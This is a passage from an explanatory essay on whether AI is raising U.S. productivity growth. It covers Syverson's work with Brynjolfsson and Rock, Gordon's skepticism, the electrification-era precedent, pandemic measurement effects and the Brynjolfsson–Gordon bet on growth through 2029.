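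The results also depend on what happens to the two million drivers. If they never work again, output per hour rises by 1.7 percent, but total output and output per person do not change. If they find other jobs of average productivity, output per hour and total output both rise by 1.7 percent. If their new jobs produce only half the average per hour, output per hour rises by about 0.8 percent. The calculation leaves out the people who would build, maintain and supervise the vehicles, although Syverson and his coauthors say elsewhere in the paper that this work could raise employment at first.

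Both examples hold output fixed. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson (2026) calls this "highly unlikely" after a surge in productivity. When a service becomes cheaper to provide, its price falls and people buy more of it. Cheaper trucking would mean more freight, and some of the displaced drivers' work would come back. He was writing about employment, but the size of the increase in demand also affects how much a fast-improving industry counts in national productivity.

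If people buy only a little more of something as it gets cheaper, they spend a smaller share of their income on it, and workers move to industries where productivity grows more slowly. A footnote in the 2017 paper concedes that this could mute the effect of AI, and that nobody knew how demand would respond in the industries concerned. Gordon (2013), in *U.S. Productivity Growth*, describes how gains in American manufacturing came to count for less as the sector shrank from 30 to 10 percent of the economy from the 1950s on. Productivity growth in manufacturing never slowed after the war, and it soared between 1996 and 2004. In the rest of the economy, productivity growth dropped from 2.95 percent a year in 1948–72 to 1.29 percent in 1972–96.

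The pace of change is the weakest part of the examples. The paper cites the economist Frank Levy, who expected slower change. He predicted that driverless technology would reduce the number of long-distance trucking jobs by only about 55,000 by 2024, compared with what it would otherwise have been. He also expected 260,000 fewer customer service jobs than official projections showed. His categories don't match the paper's exactly, but his total is about a tenth of the 3.3 million jobs in the two examples. The examples show that a few uses of AI could noticeably raise growth if employers adopted them widely, but the ten-year period is an assumption.

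### An earlier slowdown that ended

The third argument against extrapolating a slowdown comes from history. Syverson first made it in the spring 2013 issue of the International Productivity Monitor, in a short comment on an article by David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Sichel. In an article on manufacturing in the same issue, Gordon argued that the computer revival was over because growth outside manufacturing, after rising to 2.63 percent in 1996–2004, had fallen back to 1.47 percent. Syverson's historical comparison also bears on that claim.

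Syverson compared productivity since 1970 with productivity in the portable power era (1890–1940), when electric motors and combustion engines spread through the economy. The 2017 paper updates his chart, setting both series to 100 at the start of their first acceleration, 1915 for the older series and 1995 for the newer one. This lines up each year with the one 80 years earlier.

| | Portable power era | Computer era |
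|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 1890–1915 | 1970–1995 |
| Faster growth | 1915–24 | 1995–2004 |
| Slowdown | 1924–32 | from 2004 |
| Faster growth again | 1933–40, at 2.7 percent a year | |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the precedent is "no guarantee" of another acceleration. They conclude only that fast growth has followed a sluggish period before, and that one general purpose technology can raise productivity in several waves. This counts against any claim that a technology cannot raise productivity further once its first boom has ended. Sichel took the idea seriously enough to set out a "second wave" scenario for computers alongside his main forecast of 1.8 percent.

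In his 2012 paper, Gordon instead averages the whole period from 1891 to 1972, when productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year, and credits that growth to the great inventions. This average hides the interruptions that matter to Syverson. Yet Gordon's figures for output per person show slow growth from 1906 to 1928, followed by very rapid growth from 1928 to 1950. He calls the slow years a puzzle, because electricity, cars and plumbing were then reaching American cities, and suspects the data may be wrong. He attributes part of the later jump to technological advances in the 1930s and part to military spending. So Gordon also describes great inventions whose largest measured benefits came late. He thinks computers differ because businesses exhausted their potential much faster.

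The most obvious weakness of the comparison is that it is a single case. The authors also chose which years to line up in the two series, and the curves would match less well with a different choice. The Great Depression also complicates the comparison, because the older slowdown includes the collapse of 1929–32 and the fast growth after 1933 coincides with the recovery.

The timing has also turned out wrong. When Syverson wrote in 2013, the modern slowdown had lasted about eight years, the same as the one that ended in 1932. If the modern pattern trailed the earlier one by 80 years, fast growth should have returned in 2013, but it had not by 2016, the last year in the 2017 paper's data. In November 2022, Syverson told an Australian workshop that the rich countries were "15+ years into a slowdown," almost twice as long as the slowdown in the portable power era. The precedent still shows that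 a slowdown can end, but it doesn't help predict when.

Later research has also questioned why growth was slow in the early years of electrification. *Powering Up productivity*, a study of American manufacturing from 1890 to 1940, compared industries that used different amounts of energy and places at different distances from early hydroelectric plants. It found that electricity raised labor productivity quickly and for a long time, and that new equipment and changes in organization soon followed. If so, national growth may have been slow because few factories had electricity yet, and those that did may not have waited decades to benefit. This fits Syverson's argument that a new technology must spread before it affects national totals, but it fits less well with his argument that firms need many years to learn how to use it.

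### Syverson's missing number

Syverson appears never to have published a numerical forecast for productivity growth. The 2.1 percent figure is calculated from regression results he co-authored, and the driver and call-center figures show what would happen if employers made particular changes. Brynjolfsson has a public bet with Gordon, but Syverson is not part of it.

In his 2026 essay, Syverson writes that earlier booms from general purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. He calculates that a lasting increase in growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year would make GDP per person 7 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise be. He notes that some enthusiasts expect AI to add 5 to 10 points a year, which no whole economy has experienced. He does not say which of these outcomes he considers most likely, and he treats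 the size and duration of any acceleration from AI as open questions.

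## What the productivity record shows since 2017

American productivity growth has returned to roughly its postwar average since the 2017 paper. From the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by 2.2 percent a year, according to official figures in the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Between 2007 and 2019 it grew by 1.5 percent a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Productivity and Costs*, puts average growth since 1947 at 2.1 percent a year. All these figures cover business outside farming.

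| Period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 2017 to the end of 2019 | about 2.0 |
| End of 2019 to mid-2022 | about 2.0 |
| Mid-2022 to mid-2026 | about 2.2 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

The first two rows are rough calculations from the Bureau's index and from Syverson's estimate of growth after mid-2022. The first row suggests that productivity growth had begun to recover before the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT's release. But two and a half years is a short period, and Syverson treats the slow growth of the 2010s as lasting until the pandemic.

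### The pandemic swing

The average for 2019–22 hides a sharp rise and fall. In the second quarter of 2020, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 10.1 percent, or about 2.4 percent in three months. investingLive's *US Q2 nonfarm productivity +10.1% vs +7.5% expected* (2020) warned that job losses among low-wage workers had distorted the figure. Suppose a town has equal numbers of waiters, who produce $30 an hour, and programmers, who produce $90, so the average is $60. If half the waiters lose their jobs, the average rises to $70, although nobody has become more productive. It falls back to $60 when the restaurants rehire them.

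In a 2022 paper, Gordon and Hassan Sayed examined productivity during the pandemic by industry and traced the gain to services whose employees could work from home. Industries that made goods or served customers in person contributed little or nothing. In Gordon's terms, the move to remote work is another change that can happen only once.

The swing also misled optimists. When official figures showed productivity growing at an annual rate of 5.4 percent in early 2021, Brynjolfsson and Georgios Petropoulos wrote in MIT Technology Review that this was probably the start of a boom to match that of the 1990s. Syverson now describes the episode as a "blip" and thinks it was mostly a quirk of measurement.

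Single quarters are still a poor guide to the trend in productivity growth. In 2025 the annualized quarterly rate ranged from −0.9 to 5.2 percent. It was 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. That figure may change, because Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported a later upward revision to GDP.

Some of the problems that worried Gordon remain. Hours worked in the sector grew only 0.4 percent a year between the end of 2019 and mid-2026. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after inflation, less than half as fast as output per hour. Manufacturing productivity has grown just 0.5 percent a year since 2019, which fits his view that digital technology does little for physical work.

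### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Brynjolfsson and Gordon registered their bet on Long Bets, a website for long-term wagers. Brynjolfsson predicted that productivity growth in private nonfarm business would average more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The loser gives $400 to charity. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that it was "more of a reputational bet."

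Gordon argued that productivity had grown by only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s, so growth would have to rise by more than 60 percent for Brynjolfsson to win. Brynjolfsson argued that AI was affecting almost every industry and speeding up discovery. He expected a delay while companies reorganized, but a shorter one than the 30 years he says electricity took, because AI requires no special hardware or skills.

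The 1.8 percent threshold is fairly low. It is below both the postwar average and the 2.05 percent that Gordon forecast for this sector in 2010. In the Bureau's current data, productivity growth in the years before the bet is also higher than Gordon's 1.1 percent.

The Bureau's 2.2 percent can serve as the running average, since it starts from the last quarter before the bet began. By the third quarter of 2026, 6.75 years had passed:

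- Growth so far: 1.022^6.75 = 1.158, or 15.8 percent.
- Growth needed over ten years: 1.018^10 = 1.195, or 19.5 percent.
- Growth still needed: 1.195 ÷ 1.158 = 1.032, or 3.2 percent in 3.25 years.

That is just under 1 percent a year. Gordon wins only if growth falls below that rate for the rest of the decade.

| Growth from late 2026 to the end of 2029 | Average for the decade | Winner |
|---|---|---|
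| 2.2 percent (the average so far) | 2.2 percent | Brynjolfsson |
| 1.5 percent (the 2007–19 rate) | 2.0 percent | Brynjolfsson |
| 1.1 percent (Gordon's figure for the 2010s) | 1.84 percent | Brynjolfsson, narrowly |
| 0.5 percent | 1.6 percent | Gordon |

Brynjolfsson would therefore win even if the slowdown returned now. His lead is recent, though, and some of it came from revisions. In August 2025, investingLive's *US labor costs preliminary for Q2 1.6% versus 1.5% estimate* (2025) put the average since 2019 at exactly 1.8 percent. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged. That revision and growth in the latest quarter raised the average from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. If later revisions took it back to 2.0, Brynjolfsson would need growth of about 1.4 percent a year for the rest of the bet. In August 2026,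 14 people answering *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* on the forecasting site Metaculus gave him a 66 percent chance of winning.

The bet concerns only the growth rate, so a win for Brynjolfsson would not show that AI had raised it. Nearly three years of the bet had passed before ChatGPT appeared, and growth from remote work or a wave of new businesses would count in his favor too. Gordon could likewise win because of a deep recession in 2028, whatever AI had done for the companies using it.

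Even the optimists disagree about which kind of AI is raising productivity. Daniel Rock, the third author of the 2017 paper, thinks the current figures reflect the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is still too new to affect them. His view is reported in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, an essay by one of Brynjolfsson's business partners. Rock's explanation fits the dates better than crediting chatbots does, and it is closer to what the 2017 paper predicted.

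### Syverson's assessment in 2026

Syverson is more cautious than either of his co-authors. In his August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, he writes that "we do not yet know for sure" how AI is affecting productivity. He compares productivity growth of about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022 with about 1.5 percent in the 2010s. Total factor productivity has also grown faster since mid-2022, so extra equipment per worker probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

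The timing makes Syverson doubt that AI alone started the acceleration. In 2022 investment in AI was still small compared with the economy. The acceleration also began when Americans started changing jobs and founding companies at a higher rate as the pandemic eased. AI could have become a cause later, since by 2025 spending on AI infrastructure was large enough to stand out in national investment figures and more businesses were using the tools. Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts, although other lasting causes, such as the new companies, could also explain a long acceleration.

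He then looks for AI's effect by comparing sectors. He calculates each sector's contribution to national growth by multiplying its productivity growth by its share of hours worked. A sector with 5 percent of hours and 2 percent productivity growth contributes 0.1 percentage points. Syverson compares the change in each sector's contribution between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of its firms using AI in a 2025 Census survey, giving more weight to larger employers.

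Sectors that used more AI tended to show larger improvements, but the correlation is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, with a large acceleration and little use of AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson says that leaving it out means "treading on thin statistical ice," and he is right, because removing the case that fits worst makes almost any pattern look stronger.

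Remote work also complicates this comparison. The industries that use AI most are information, finance and professional services, where many people can work from home, and Gordon and Sayed had found the pandemic gains in that kind of work. A strong correlation might therefore partly reflect the move to remote work, especially as about half of the period from 2019 to 2025 came before ChatGPT.

The acceleration is also smaller than earlier ones. Growth has risen by 0.7 percentage points, while Syverson says past general purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 points for a decade or two. Goldman Sachs has forecast that generative AI could raise US productivity by 15 percent over ten years once most firms have adopted it. That would be 1.4 points a year, near the top of Syverson's range.

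Syverson is wary of forecasts that AI will add 5 to 10 points a year, and he thinks such a surge might displace workers faster than other employers could hire them. Moll and Imas (2026) take a similar view of total GDP in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, calling growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 percent.

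Syverson warns that slow measured growth, even after most firms had adopted AI, would not show that AI was having no effect, because the J-curve can hide gains for well over a decade. If growth stays at 2.2 percent, AI becomes a more likely cause, and if growth slows, the J-curve could still explain why. National figures can therefore provide little evidence against his view, so any test has to compare firms.

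### Other explanations for the faster growth

Brynjolfsson had gone further than Syverson in February 2026. In a Financial Times article titled "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible," he argued that the US was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase." According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he based this on official statisticians having revised job growth down by about 403,000 while GDP grew at a rate of 3.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025, so fewer workers were apparently producing more.

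Only the first of these has held up. The lower count of hours is now part of the official productivity data, but the November 2026 figures that Brown reported put GDP growth in that quarter at 0.2 percent. Brynjolfsson and Rock, but not Syverson, co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI, so they have a commercial interest in the question.

Fortune (2026) discussed Brynjolfsson's article alongside the doubts of Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Adapting Solow's remark about computers, Slok said that AI was everywhere "except in the incoming macroeconomic data." He also saw no sign of it in profit margins outside the seven largest technology companies. He said a J-curve might or might not explain this.

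In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's effect on national productivity was still small and that the recent pickup probably had causes that predate generative AI. AI use was growing fast, but most firms used it lightly or not at all. The Congressional Budget Office, which had cut its productivity forecast in 2017, also included only a small boost from AI in its February 2026 projections.

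Spending on AI can raise GDP before anyone's work becomes more efficient. A new data center counts as output when a company builds it, whether or not its computers are ever useful. The effect on productivity is less direct, because the hours spent building it count too.

Labor hoarding may also explain some of the recent productivity growth. Employers who struggled to find staff after the pandemic may have kept more people than they needed. When demand rose, they could increase output without hiring, which would raise output per hour with no change in technology. In the official data, output rose by 6.0 percent from early 2024 to mid-2026, while hours rose by only 0.7 percent. This is consistent with labor hoarding, but equally with new technology saving labor. Idle staff can absorb extra work only until they are fully busy, so hoarding becomes a weaker explanation with each further year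 of growth.

The count of workers may also be wrong. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* put the trend in US productivity growth at 2.5 percent but raised the possibility that immigration had affected the figures. If surveys miss some immigrants' hours while GDP includes what they produce, measured output per hour will be too high.

### Better machines and the national totals

AI has improved far more than the productivity figures have. In 2017 Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson could point to software that labeled photographs more accurately than people. Moll and Imas say an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, and cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Programmers now hand much of their work to AI. Rock told his business partner that he had produced 10,000 lines of usable code in one day. Anyone who doubted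 in 2017 that AI would keep improving was wrong, but Gordon's doubts were mainly about how much it would add to total economic output.

In software, a large gain in coding can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Before a program reaches users, someone has to decide what it should do, check the code and fix what fails. If AI speeds up only the writing, the other steps delay the release. Gordon made the same point about delivery drivers. A 30 percent gain is still large, and releases may catch up as companies change how they review and test code, which one would expect from Syverson's argument.

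Supervising AI also takes time. The law firm Wilson Sonsini built a tool to review contracts for cloud services, and a lawyer checks the results. Annie Datesh, the firm's chief innovation officer, told Marketplace in 2025 that the tool was like a new employee, who slows everyone down at first. She expected it to eventually let the firm serve more clients.

Employers have not cut jobs on the scale of the 2017 paper's two examples, which supposed they could eventually need 3.3 million fewer drivers and call-center workers. Syverson writes that AI has so far had "remarkably little employment effect," and Carollo and colleagues call its labor-market effects small and mixed. In early 2025, Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs saw limited signs that AI was slowing job growth in customer service and a few other office occupations. Driverless vehicles and automated call centers have therefore probably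 contributed little to the faster productivity growth since 2022.
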